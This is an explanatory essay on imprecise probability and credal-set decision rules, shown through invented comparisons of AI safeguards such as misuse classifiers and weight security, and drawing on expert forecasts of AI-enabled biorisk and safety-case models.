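# Comparing AI safeguards with imprecise probabilities

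## What imprecise probabilities are, and how incomparable differs from equal

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of the usual single one. It suits decisions based on thin evidence. Choosing an AI safeguard, meaning any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, is often such a decision. Suppose a company has money for one more safeguard. It can buy a better misuse classifier, a program that screens requests to the company's model and blocks those that look like attempts to cause harm. Or it can buy better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run without any screening. The better purchase depends on whether more harm would come through the company's own service or through a stolen copy, and nobody at the company can tell which.

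The standard method asks for a probability anyway. Let *p* be the probability that misuse of the company's service will be the main route to harm next year, and 1 − *p* the probability that theft will be. The net benefit of a safeguard is the harm it prevents minus what it costs, in one common unit, here millions of dollars. In this invented example both safeguards cost 3. The classifier prevents harm worth 13 if misuse is the main route and 1 if theft is; weight protection prevents 3 and 11. That gives these net benefits:

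| | Misuse is the main route | Theft is the main route |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | 10 | −2 |
| Weight protection | 0 | 8 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its net benefit in each state multiplied by the probability of that state. For the classifier this is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 2. For weight protection it is 8(1 − *p*). These calculations treat every million as worth the same and ignore risk aversion. At *p* = 0.5 both options have an expected value of 4. The classifier has the higher expected value when *p* is above 0.5, and weight protection does when *p* is below 0.5. Anyone who gives a single value for *p* can therefore rank the two options or find that they are equal.

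But suppose the evidence shows only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The credal set is the set of all probability distributions consistent with the evidence, in this case one for each *p* in that range. Each option now has a lower and an upper expectation, which are its smallest and largest expected net benefit over the set. Because expected net benefit is linear in *p*, these occur at the two ends of the range. The classifier's expected net benefit ranges from 1.6 to 6.4, and weight protection's from 2.4 to 5.6. Weight protection is better by 4 at *p* = 0.3, and the classifier is better by 4 at *p* = 0.7. The two options are incomparable because neither has the higher expected net benefit under every distribution in the set, and they are not equal under all of them.

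### The credal set as a committee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the credal set to a committee. Each member is sure of one precise distribution, and the committee as a whole represents the decision maker's state of belief. In the example, one member is sure that *p* is 0.3, another that it is 0.41, and so on through the range.

The decision maker believes whatever all the probability functions in the set agree on. Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of snow in London. If every function in the set gives snow on New Year's Day a higher probability than snow on Midsummer's Day, the decision maker considers the first more likely, even without a definite probability for either. Where the functions disagree, some questions about the decision maker's beliefs have no answer.

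The lowest and highest expected net benefits are a poor substitute for the full set of probabilities. Suppose a rival supplier offers the same classifier for half a million less. Every member of the committee puts the cheaper one ahead by exactly 0.5. But its expected net benefit runs from 2.1 to 6.9 and the original's from 1.6 to 6.4, so someone looking only at these heavily overlapping ranges might think the choice was close. The ranges leave out how the two expectations move together as *p* changes, which is needed to compare them.

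### An unknown probability and an indeterminate one

A probability range from 0.3 to 0.7 can mean two different things. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that defenders of the standard theory kept confusing the two. On what he called the "black box" reading, the decision maker has one definite probability distribution, or is at least committed to having one, and the set of distributions is a list of guesses about which it is. The list is long because introspection is crude. On the "permissibility" reading, there is no single distribution to identify. Several are permissible for calculating expected values, and the set fully describes the person's judgment.

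The black-box reading is compatible with what Levi calls strict Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent always has exactly one probability distribution to act on. Strict Bayesians have long granted that people are forgetful, emotional and bad at arithmetic. Levi agrees, and adds that these failings don't count against strict Bayesianism in particular, because people would fall short of any other ideal of rationality in the same way. But he argues that even superhumans without these failings should sometimes decline to settle on a number, and that they may do so from "a very clear and cool judgment" that a definite number would be arbitrary on the evidence. Whether evidence can require imprecision, rather than just permit it, is a separate dispute.

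Peter Walley, a statistician whose 1991 book is the standard treatment, drew a similar distinction between a correct probability that nobody knows and an indeterminate one. Comparing safeguards can involve both. The share of a fixed batch of attack prompts that gets past a classifier is a definite number, which a company can find by running the batch and counting. The probability that theft will do more harm than misuse next year may be indeterminate, and there is no batch to run to find it. Levi would reserve "imprecise" for unknown probabilities and call the others "indeterminate". Most of the field follows Walley in using "imprecise" for both.

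Someone who believes in a single hidden distribution should estimate it and use the same estimate in every choice that rests on the same evidence, but someone who holds that several distributions are permissible does not have to.

### The small-improvement test

Two options are equal only if they have the same expected net benefit under every distribution in the credal set. Incomparable options don't meet this condition, even though neither is better than the other. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. If the options were equal, the improved one is now better, but if they were incomparable, they may still be incomparable.

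If the company is certain that *p* is 0.5, the classifier and weight protection are tied at 4 before any discount. Taking half a million off the classifier's price raises it to 4.5 and puts it ahead, as would any other discount, however small. With the credal set from 0.3 to 0.7, the two safeguards remain incomparable after the discount, because the classifier has 2.1 against 5.6 for weight protection at *p* = 0.3, and 6.9 against 2.4 at *p* = 0.7. A discount is worth the same in both states, so it would have to exceed 4 to put the classifier ahead under every distribution in the set. The classifier's full price is only 3, so the two would remain incomparable even if it were free.

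Leonard Savage, who gave the standard theory its best-known axioms, hinted at this test in 1954, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In the most familiar version, by Joseph Raz, a person chooses between good careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem better. Raz's example involves values that are hard to measure on a common scale, whereas the two safeguards share a unit and are incomparable because of the probabilities.

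The test does not by itself show that incomparability exists. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that it relies on a form of transitivity: if A-plus is better than A, and A is equal to B, then A-plus must be better than B. Decision theorists usually accept both this and completeness, the principle that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. The career judgments conflict with the two principles taken together, but a person could resolve the conflict just as well by dropping transitivity as by dropping completeness.

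Raleigh is right about the careers, but the objection is weaker against credal sets. With a credal set, "better" means higher under every distribution and "equal" means the same under every distribution, so transitivity follows from the definitions. If every committee member scores A-plus above A, and scores A and B the same, then every member scores A-plus above B. A credal set may still be the wrong model of a rational person's judgment. Some philosophers would say that it is, and that either one safeguard is better or the two are equal, but we lack the knowledge to tell which. That view is close to the black-box reading. Others, including John Broome, attribute hard cases like Raz's to vagueness in the word "better". Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par", which is neither equality nor a failure of comparison.

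The philosopher Mark Kaplan makes the same distinction for states of mind. A person who is indifferent between two options has determined that they are equally good. An undecided person also lacks a preference, but that lack is "born of no such determination" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Both people may act the same way and pick an option arbitrarily.

Behaviourists conclude from this that there is no distinction to draw between incomparable and equal options. The company must eventually buy something, and they can say it at least weakly preferred whatever it bought. James Joyce (the decision theorist) replies that choices only sometimes reveal what a person wants, and that nobody can tell which ones do without appealing to facts about the person's mind. He adds that a strict behaviourist also can't make sense of explaining a choice by the reasons for it. The encyclopedia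 goes further and says that small improvements make the distinction show up in behaviour. That seems right, provided one looks at more than one choice. A manager who picks weight protection over the discounted classifier might prefer it. But suppose the same manager, on the same evidence, would have picked the full-price classifier over weight protection, and would rather pay less for the classifier than more. No ranking, with or without ties, fits all of these preferences and choices. A behaviourist can still say that the manager's preferences changed between choices, but it is hard to see a reason to say so apart from behaviourism itself.

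### Where the idea came from

Doubts about putting a number on every uncertainty go back at least to George Boole in the 1850s. In his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes held that for some pairs of probabilities "no comparison of magnitude is possible". But he meant probability as a logical relation between propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* leaves open whether he would have welcomed the later theory. The idea of representing an incomplete ordering of events by likelihood with a set of probability functions, one for each way of filling in the gaps, goes back at least to Bernard Koopman in 1940. I. J. Good wrote that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values, and he introduced the black box metaphor. From 1974, Levi built a theory of belief and choice on sets of distributions, which he called credal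 sets. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* drew much of this work together in 1991 and did the most to popularize the term "imprecise probability".

### The Ellsberg urn

The theory's best-known example comes from outside that line of work. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, was looking for choices that reasonable people would stand by and that no assignment of probabilities could explain. One of his cases uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow (black or yellow in Ellsberg's original) in a proportion nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows:

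| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I over II, and many of the same people choose IV over III. Write *r*, *b* and *y* for the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring I to II requires *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, and a person with definite probabilities would take the better chance of the $100.

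A credal set can represent the urn. Every distribution in the set gives red a probability of one third, but blue can have any probability from 0 to two thirds, with yellow taking the remainder. Bet I has an expected value of $33.33 under every distribution, while II ranges from $0 to $66.67. Bet IV has an expected value of $66.67 under every distribution, while III ranges from $33.33 to $100. Bets I and II are therefore incomparable, as are III and IV. A cautious person who chooses by the lower expectation, one of several possible decision rules, picks I over II and IV over III.

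Levi's two readings differ on this example. If the person has a single hidden distribution, it applies to both choices, so anyone who takes I over II should take III over IV. If many distributions are permissible, the person may take I in one choice and IV in the other without holding that I is better than II or that IV is better than III. Levi stresses that the two choices are made on separate occasions. If both are instead offered together on one draw, taking I and IV pays $100 whatever the colour, and so does taking II and III.

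Researchers disagree somewhat about how common the pattern is. Ellsberg relied on informal questioning. In his other well-known case, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 in an unknown mix. Most of the people he asked preferred to bet on the known urn whichever colour won, and a small minority preferred the unknown one. Many later experiments found the same tendency. But *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, which used an urn of ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, suggests that the pattern is rarer than people usually suppose. Whether the choices are rational depends less on how many people make them than on whether they can be defended, and that question arises even if only a few people understand the contradiction and keep their choices.

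Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer a more awkward explanation of Ellsberg's pattern. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet may well know something or have rigged the odds, and people could be carrying that suspicion over to an urn where it doesn't belong. A model with precise probabilities and a scheming opponent can also produce this pattern. With safeguards, the suspicion is often justified. An attacker who finds the company's service well screened may try to steal the weights instead, and in that case *p* itself depends on which safeguard the company buys. The two-state calculation above leaves out this dependence.

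## Building the set of probabilities for a safeguard's effect

The example assumed a range for *p*, from 0.3 to 0.7. With real safeguards, most of the effort goes into finding the range. A company can ask experts and see how much their answers differ. It can model how harm comes about and put ranges on the model's inputs. Or it can take a few failure rates that it trusts and calculate what follows from them without further assumptions.

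### The spread of expert forecasts

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, was then the largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs) had reached various capabilities, and again with safeguards added.

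The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year, or 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median fell back to 0.4% if two measures were also in place. AI companies would keep their models' weights closed and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The law would also require sellers of synthetic nucleic acids, such as DNA, to screen their customers and orders.

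A company can't use the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% directly in a comparison, because it covers two measures at once. The first measure also combines control of the weights with protection against misuse, which are close to the two options in the example. If neither measure makes things worse, either one alone could account for anything from none of the fall to all of it. They might be substitutes, so that the second adds little to the first, or neither might do much without the other.

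The fall is also a difference between two medians, and it may be a fall that no expert expects. Suppose one expert thinks the two measures would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, a second from 1.25% to 0.1%, and a third from 3% to 2.9%. The medians are 1.25% before and 0.4% after, as in the survey, but two of the three experts expect a fall of only 0.1 percentage points. A credal set for a safeguard's effect therefore has to keep each expert's forecasts with and without the safeguard together, because summarizing them separately loses the change each expert expects.

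The error bars in the institute's chart of capability scenarios are 95% confidence intervals for the median, so they indicate how far the median might move with another sample of experts. With a large enough sample, they would shrink to almost nothing even if the experts disagreed just as much, so they can't substitute for the set of probabilities.

The disagreement can span orders of magnitude. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a nearly identical question. The main change was that outbreaks costing $1 trillion also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but the lower quartile was 0.005% and the upper quartile was 1%, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

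A forecast given only as a number also omits the reasons for it. Two people who forecast 0.005% and 1% may disagree about how many people would attempt an attack, how many could succeed, or how far a disease would spread. The value of a safeguard that affects only one of these factors depends on which one it is.

### Risk models with ranges as inputs

A risk model splits the forecast into parts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an "uplift model", which estimates how much an AI assistant adds to a risk that exists anyway. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The model uses the results of a test of safeguards to estimate yearly harm.

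The developer starts by hiring a red team, people who test the safeguards by trying to get harmful requests answered, and records how long each of them takes. Surveyed experts supply most of the other inputs: the expected number of attempts at serious harm per year, *a*; the expected damage from a successful attempt, *D*; and the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time *t* that people would put into an attempt. The last input is a curve, *s*(*t*), for the probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Yearly risk is then

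*R* = *aD* ∫ *s*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average probability of success over everyone who tries. The developer calculates *R* three times, with different success curves: one for a world without the assistant, one for the assistant without safeguards, and one for the assistant with them. Experts estimate the first curve, and tests of what the assistant can do help them estimate the second. To get the third, the developer delays the second by the amount of time the safeguards added to the red team's work. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success after ten weeks with the unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add fifteen weeks. With safeguards, the same attempt reaches 5% only after twenty-five weeks. Fewer people will persist that long, so the average probability of success falls.

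Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. For comparing safeguards, it is more useful to take the risk with the unsafeguarded assistant minus the risk with the safeguarded one, since that difference is the harm the safeguards prevent.

The next step is to put ranges on the inputs. In a hypothetical case, there are between 2 and 20 attempts a year (*a*), a success does between $50 million and $500 million of damage (*D*), and the average probability of success is 5% without safeguards and between 1% and 3% with them. The prevented harm is *aD* times the drop in that probability, so it ranges from 2 × 50 × 0.02, or $2 million a year, to 20 × 500 × 0.04, or $400 million a year. Testing the safeguards more thoroughly could remove only a factor of two from this 200-fold range, because the rest comes from *a* and *D*, which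 red teams can't measure.

Much of that width may not affect the comparison, though. If a second safeguard costs the same as the first but leaves attempts with an average probability of success one percentage point higher, it prevents less harm for every value of *a* and *D*. As with the discounted classifier, the overlap between the two ranges doesn't matter. This reasoning holds only when both safeguards act on the same attempts. Weight protection acts on theft, which has its own frequency and damage, so *a* and *D* don't cancel when it is compared with a safeguard that acts on those attempts.

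Clymer and colleagues describe the result as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They write that some of its six main assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error should overstate the risk. This is sensible for deciding whether an assistant is safe enough to deploy, although they warn that too much caution amounts to crying wolf. It is less helpful for estimating a safeguard's value. In the invented case, the cautious choices are 20 attempts, $500 million, and the weakest effect for the safeguards, a drop of two percentage points. Together they give prevented harm of $200 million, which is neither end of the range, because high values for *a* and *D* raise the safeguard's estimated benefit as well as the estimated risk, while a weak effect lowers the benefit.

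Putting ranges on a model's inputs also doesn't change the model's form. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, whatever the assistant can do. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes instead that more people would try if they expected to succeed, and raises the rate of attempts for most groups when AI becomes more capable. If this is right, a safeguard that makes success less likely also prevents some attempts, and Clymer and colleagues' model undervalues it however wide the input ranges are. A careful analyst would include distributions from both models in the credal set.

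Righetti's report for GovAI estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Each range describes the spread of a single probability distribution, not a credal set. Righetti gave each uncertain input a distribution, drew from the distributions 100,000 times, and reported where the middle 90% of the outcomes fell. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces one distribution with one expected value, so somebody who accepted all of it could rank any two safeguards that the model covers. Building a credal set would mean rerunning the simulation with every choice of input distributions that the evidence leaves open.

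An example in Righetti's instructions to reviewers shows how much the choice of curve can matter. In it, a disaster has a small chance of killing ten million people. A log-normal curve (a skewed bell curve) that misses this tail gives 0.4 million expected deaths, one that exaggerates it gives 2.7 million, and one cut off at ten million gives 1.7 million. The estimated value of a safeguard that works mainly against the worst disasters would therefore differ greatly between the three curves.

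*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models for attacks on computer systems. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and the damage it does. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. LLMs simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk.

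The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. They also varied more when the experts had to reason from a harder AI test. So the ranges are widest for the most capable systems, where the choice of safeguard matters most. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk and were less uncertain than the humans, particularly at high levels of capability. Using the simulated experts as the committee would give a smaller credal set, but characters played by a language model have far more in common than people do, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could find out exactly where they disagree.

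### Bounds that do not assume independence

Companies often defend a system with several layers, so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past another. Suppose each of two layers fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against 1% of attacks. If both layers miss the same attacks, both fail against 10% and the second layer adds nothing. If they miss entirely different attacks, every attack is stopped by at least one layer. So if we know only the two failure rates, the share of attacks that get past both layers could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

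If two layers fail with probabilities *x* and *y*, the probability that both fail is at most the smaller of *x* and *y*, and at least *x* + *y* − 1, or zero if that is negative. These limits go back to Boole and are usually named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They give a credal set without requiring experts to guess how the layers interact.

Bounds that assume nothing about how the layers' failures are related can be too wide to help with a purchase. A company that has the first layer and is considering the second learns only that it would stop between none and all of the attacks that now get through. Adding a third layer with the same failure rate wouldn't bring the upper limit below 10%. Most companies know more than this. An attacker skilled enough to defeat one layer is probably more likely than average to defeat the next, and if so, the layers fail together at least as often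 as they would if their failures were independent. The range becomes 1% to 10%, and the independent figure is now the best case. If a test showed that the second layer stops at least half of what the first one misses, the upper limit would drop to 5%.

That is a reason to test layers together. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the red team's main test runs against most of the safeguards at once, so the result already includes overlapping failures. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause.

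A safety case is an argument that fails if any one of its parts fails. If the claims at the bottom of the case together imply the claim at the top, a method known as the sum of doubts bounds the probability that the top claim is false: it is at most the sum of the probabilities that the bottom claims are false. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch rests on eleven bottom claims, including that the red team is more competent than the people it stands in for and that the safeguards will stay in place. If each has a 2% probability of being false, the probability that the top claim is false is at most 22%.

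Assuming independence would give 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, which is close to the 22% from adding the doubts. The assumption hardly matters here because, when the doubts are small and independent, two claims are rarely false at once. For the two layers, it made a tenfold difference to the worst case. Adding the doubts also requires a source for the 2% figure. For several of the eleven claims, the evidence that Clymer and colleagues list is expert assessment, which has the same problem as the previous method.

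Dependence also affects risk models that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Righetti warned reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency to get too low a number when multiplying many probabilities. If 1% of people could get through the first stage of a difficult task and 10% could get through the second, the product is 0.1%. But the people who manage the first stage are likely to be unusually able and determined, and perhaps nearly all of them would manage the second, so the share who get through both could be close to 1%, the most the bounds allow.

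### How wide to make the set

A set that is too narrow may leave out the truth, and one that is too wide makes all the safeguards incomparable. There is no formula for the right width. A workable test is to include a distribution only if someone can give a reason, based on the evidence, for taking it seriously. "It can't be ruled out" isn't enough, because that is true of nearly every distribution, and people who don't want to be proved wrong have a motive to say it.

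A company can also ask how wide the set can be before the ranking is no longer certain. One way to build the set is to give a best guess a weight of 90% and leave the other 10% to any distribution at all. A best guess of *p* = 0.6 then becomes a range from 0.54 to 0.64. The classifier beats weight protection whenever *p* is above 0.5, so it leads across this whole range. It stays ahead for any weight on the best guess above five sixths, so a company that is more confident than that in its guess doesn't need to settle the exact width.

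The source of the width also matters. Ten experts might each say that they can't narrow *p* down further than 0.3 to 0.7. Or five might be sure that it is 0.3 and five that it is 0.7. The lowest and highest values are the same, but in the second case at least five experts are wrong, and exchanging evidence may show which. In the first case the experts have nothing more to tell each other, so they need new evidence to narrow the range.

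Righetti's reviewers, six subject experts and five skilled forecasters, each gave a low and a high estimate for every input, and in several places one reviewer's range didn't overlap with another's. Yet the two groups' ranges were similar to each other and to Righetti's, and the differences between them were much smaller than the ranges themselves. A group range can hide disagreement, though, because it runs from the median of the low estimates to the median of the high ones. If three reviewers gave 0.01–0.1%, 0.2–0.5% and 1–10%, the group range would be 0.2–0.5%, which excludes two of the reviewers' ranges entirely.

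Taking the widest limits any expert gives has a different fault. Experts may give a very wide range because they know more about the difficulties or just because they are cautious, so the outer limits of the set will depend on whoever is most knowledgeable or most cautious. Murray and colleagues found that their experts differed a lot in how confident they were about judging their own uncertainty.

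### Averaging the experts or keeping them apart

The company can avoid most of this difficulty by averaging the experts' probabilities. Murray and colleagues do this by running the simulation for each expert and combining the results into a single mixture distribution. Averaging preserves the ranking when every expert puts the same safeguard ahead, but when they disagree it produces a ranking that the experts as a group don't share. Suppose one expert puts *p* at 0.3 and another at 0.72. The first thinks weight protection is better by 4 million, the second thinks the classifier is better by 4.4 million, and the average puts the classifier ahead by 0.2 million. A small change in either expert's probability would reverse that ranking.

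The answer also depends on which kind of average one uses. The quartiles that Parry and colleagues found, 0.005% and 1%, have an ordinary average of about 0.5%. Their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, is about 0.07%. The evidence about epidemics gives no reason to prefer either formula, so someone who averages to avoid an arbitrary probability still has to choose between two answers that differ by a factor of seven.

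A more technical objection to averaging, which seems weaker than it looks, is that it can make two layers' failures correlated even when two experts agree they are independent. Suppose one expert thinks each layer fails 10% of the time and the other thinks 50%. They put the probability of both layers failing at 1% and 25%. The averages are 30% for each layer and 13% for both, although independence would give 9%. But if one layer fails, that is some evidence for the more pessimistic expert, so a person unsure which expert to trust should then worry more about the other layer.

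Data could in principle determine how much weight each model gets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites work on Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that better predicted what happened. For disasters that haven't happened, there is little data to update the weights, so they stay close to the analyst's initial choices.

There is still a strong argument for averaging, because a single member of a credal set can prevent two safeguards from being ranked. If 76 of 77 forecasters favour the classifier and one favours weight protection, the two safeguards are incomparable, whether that one forecaster has good reasons or misread the question. Righetti thought some survey answers were so high that the respondents had probably misunderstood the question. An average gives each such answer a weight of only 1/77. A company that keeps the set needs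 a way to remove bad answers, and should choose it before seeing which safeguard benefits.

On balance, it is better to average the experts' probabilities only after the comparison is over, if at all, because a company can't recover the original set from the average.

### When the truth is outside the set

Neither approach helps if all the experts are wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its participants when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median respondent in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* expected this to happen after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025.

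For the virology test, a credal set running from 2030 to 2040 would have looked suitably cautious but missed the actual date. The spread of opinion measures how much experts disagree, not how wrong they are. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of AI forecasts and also found that nearly everybody had expected too little progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. But pushing every estimate upward would be a mistake, since participants in the survey by Parry and colleagues overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in a laboratory trial.

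A group's past forecasting errors are a better guide to how wide the set should be than its members' current agreement. If the group's dates for AI capabilities have been off by five years, its next set of dates should extend at least five years beyond the earliest forecast, even if all its members now agree.

Conditional forecasts partly protect a survey from becoming outdated. The institute had asked what the risk would be in 2028 if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, and the median expert said 1.5%, five times the 0.3% baseline. The early result was consistent with that forecast and made 1.5% the relevant figure. A company still building its set around 0.3% was using an answer whose assumptions no longer held. Some of the experts might reply that the test mattered less than they had thought. That would be a reason to let the set run from 0.3% to 1.5%, but hardly to keep it at 0.3%.

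## Finding which safeguards survive comparison

Once a company has a credal set, it can drop any safeguard that is clearly worse than the alternatives. The three main rules for deciding what counts as "clearly worse" are interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility. They all give the same result as the ordinary method when the set contains a single distribution, but can give different results when it contains more.

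Suppose a company can afford one of five safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that harm comes through hosted access (the company's own service) and 1 − *p* the probability that it comes through stolen weights. The evidence is consistent with any value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.75. Net benefits are again in millions of dollars.

| Safeguard | Hosted access | Stolen weights | Expected net benefit | Range |
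|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers | 10 | 0 | 10*p* | 3 to 7.5 |
| B: weight security | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* | 2.5 to 7 |
| C: mixed package | 7 | 5 | 5 + 2*p* | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| D: general measure | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| E: stricter classifiers | 10.2 | −1 | 11.2*p* − 1 | 2.36 to 7.4 |

The stricter classifiers block slightly more misuse than the ordinary ones, but they also turn away more honest customers, with no benefit in return if the harm comes from a stolen copy of the model. The general measure might be a faster emergency response, which helps equally however the harm occurs.

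A point ranking of the five depends on the value of *p* the analyst picks. At 0.4, weight security leads with 6. At 0.525, the middle of the range, the mixed package leads with 6.05 and weight security comes last. At 0.65, the classifiers lead with 6.5, up from fourth at 0.4.

### Interval dominance

Write *P*(*X*) for the expected net benefit of safeguard *X* under the distribution *P*. Interval dominance drops *X* if some other safeguard *Y* satisfies

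max *P*(*X*) < min *P*(*Y*),

where the maximum and the minimum are each taken over the whole credal set. In other words, the upper expectation of *X* is below the lower expectation of *Y*.

All five safeguards pass, because the highest lower expectation is the general measure's 5.7 and each of the other four has an upper expectation above that. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) has a similar example with six bets on a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. There, the rule drops a bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, because its expected value is at most 2.30 and another bet pays 2.35 whatever happens.

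Interval dominance drops so little because it compares expectations that may occur at different values of *p*. The classifiers' lower expectation, 3, occurs at *p* = 0.3, while the stricter classifiers' upper expectation, 7.4, occurs at *p* = 0.75. The rule compares the two as though the stricter classifiers might be better by 4.4, but no value of *p* gives both.

### Maximality

Maximality uses the same distribution for both safeguards. It drops *X* if there is a safeguard *Y* such that

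*P*(*Y*) > *P*(*X*) for every *P* in the credal set.

The ordinary classifiers are worth 10*p* and the stricter ones 11.2*p* − 1, so the ordinary ones are worth 1 − 1.2*p* more. This difference falls from 0.64 at *p* = 0.3 to 0.10 at *p* = 0.75. Maximality rules out the stricter classifiers because the ordinary ones are better at every *p* in this range.

Every member of the committee prefers the ordinary classifiers, even though the two ranges overlap from 3 to 7.4. As with the discounted classifier, then, overlapping ranges don't prove that the two safeguards are incomparable. The company has to subtract one safeguard's figure from the other's at each value of *p* before finding the range of the difference. This time the difference changes with *p*, but its sign stays the same.

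Which safeguards survive depends on the upper limit of the credal set. The stricter classifiers are better than the ordinary ones if harm comes through hosted access, so the company can't rule them out without some upper limit on *p*. They are the best of the five when *p* is above about 0.83, so a company that set its upper limit at 0.85 would have to keep them.

Of the ten possible pairs, this is the only one with a winner. The mixed package comes close to beating the general measure. It is ahead whenever *p* is above 0.35, but the set also includes values from 0.3 to 0.35, where the general measure is ahead by up to 0.1. Four safeguards therefore survive under maximality: the classifiers, weight security, the mixed package and the general measure.

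### E-admissibility

E-admissibility asks whether a safeguard is ever the best choice. It keeps *X* only if

there is a *P* in the credal set such that *P*(*X*) ≥ *P*(*Y*) for every *Y*.

When only one probability is unknown, each safeguard's expected net benefit can be graphed as a straight line against *p*. E-admissibility keeps the safeguards whose lines are highest somewhere between 0.3 and 0.75. Weight security is highest up to *p* = 0.417, the mixed package from there to 0.625, and the classifiers above that. The general measure's flat line at 5.7 is always below at least one of the others, so the rule drops it along with the stricter classifiers.

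A safeguard survives maximality if, for each rival, some member of the committee rates it at least as high as that rival. It can be a different member each time. The general measure survives because members who put *p* above 0.43 prefer it to weight security, while only those who put *p* below 0.35 prefer it to the mixed package. No member belongs to both groups, so nobody thinks the general measure is best. It therefore fails E-admissibility, which requires a single member who rates the safeguard at least as high as all its rivals.

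*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives a simpler example. One bet pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, another bet does the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. Whatever it is, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the certain 0.4 is never best. But each bet's expected value can be as low as 0.25, so neither bet beats the 0.4 for every probability in that range.

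The company therefore can't apply E-admissibility by comparing safeguards two at a time. If a supplier withdraws the mixed package, the general measure becomes the best choice for *p* between 0.43 and 0.57, so it is E-admissible again. Under maximality, the withdrawal doesn't affect whether the general measure survives. A company using E-admissibility needs the complete list of options before it drops any, and must apply the rule again if the list changes.

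### A mix that beats a survivor

Suppose the company rolls a die and buys weight security if it shows a one and the mixed package otherwise. If harm comes through hosted access, the average net benefit is ⅙ × 0 + ⅚ × 7, or 5.83. If it comes through stolen weights, the average is ⅙ × 10 + ⅚ × 5, which is also 5.83. Rolling the die is therefore worth 5.83 whatever *p* is, compared with 5.7 for the general measure. Any probability of choosing weight security from 8% to 19% also beats the general measure over the whole range of *p*.

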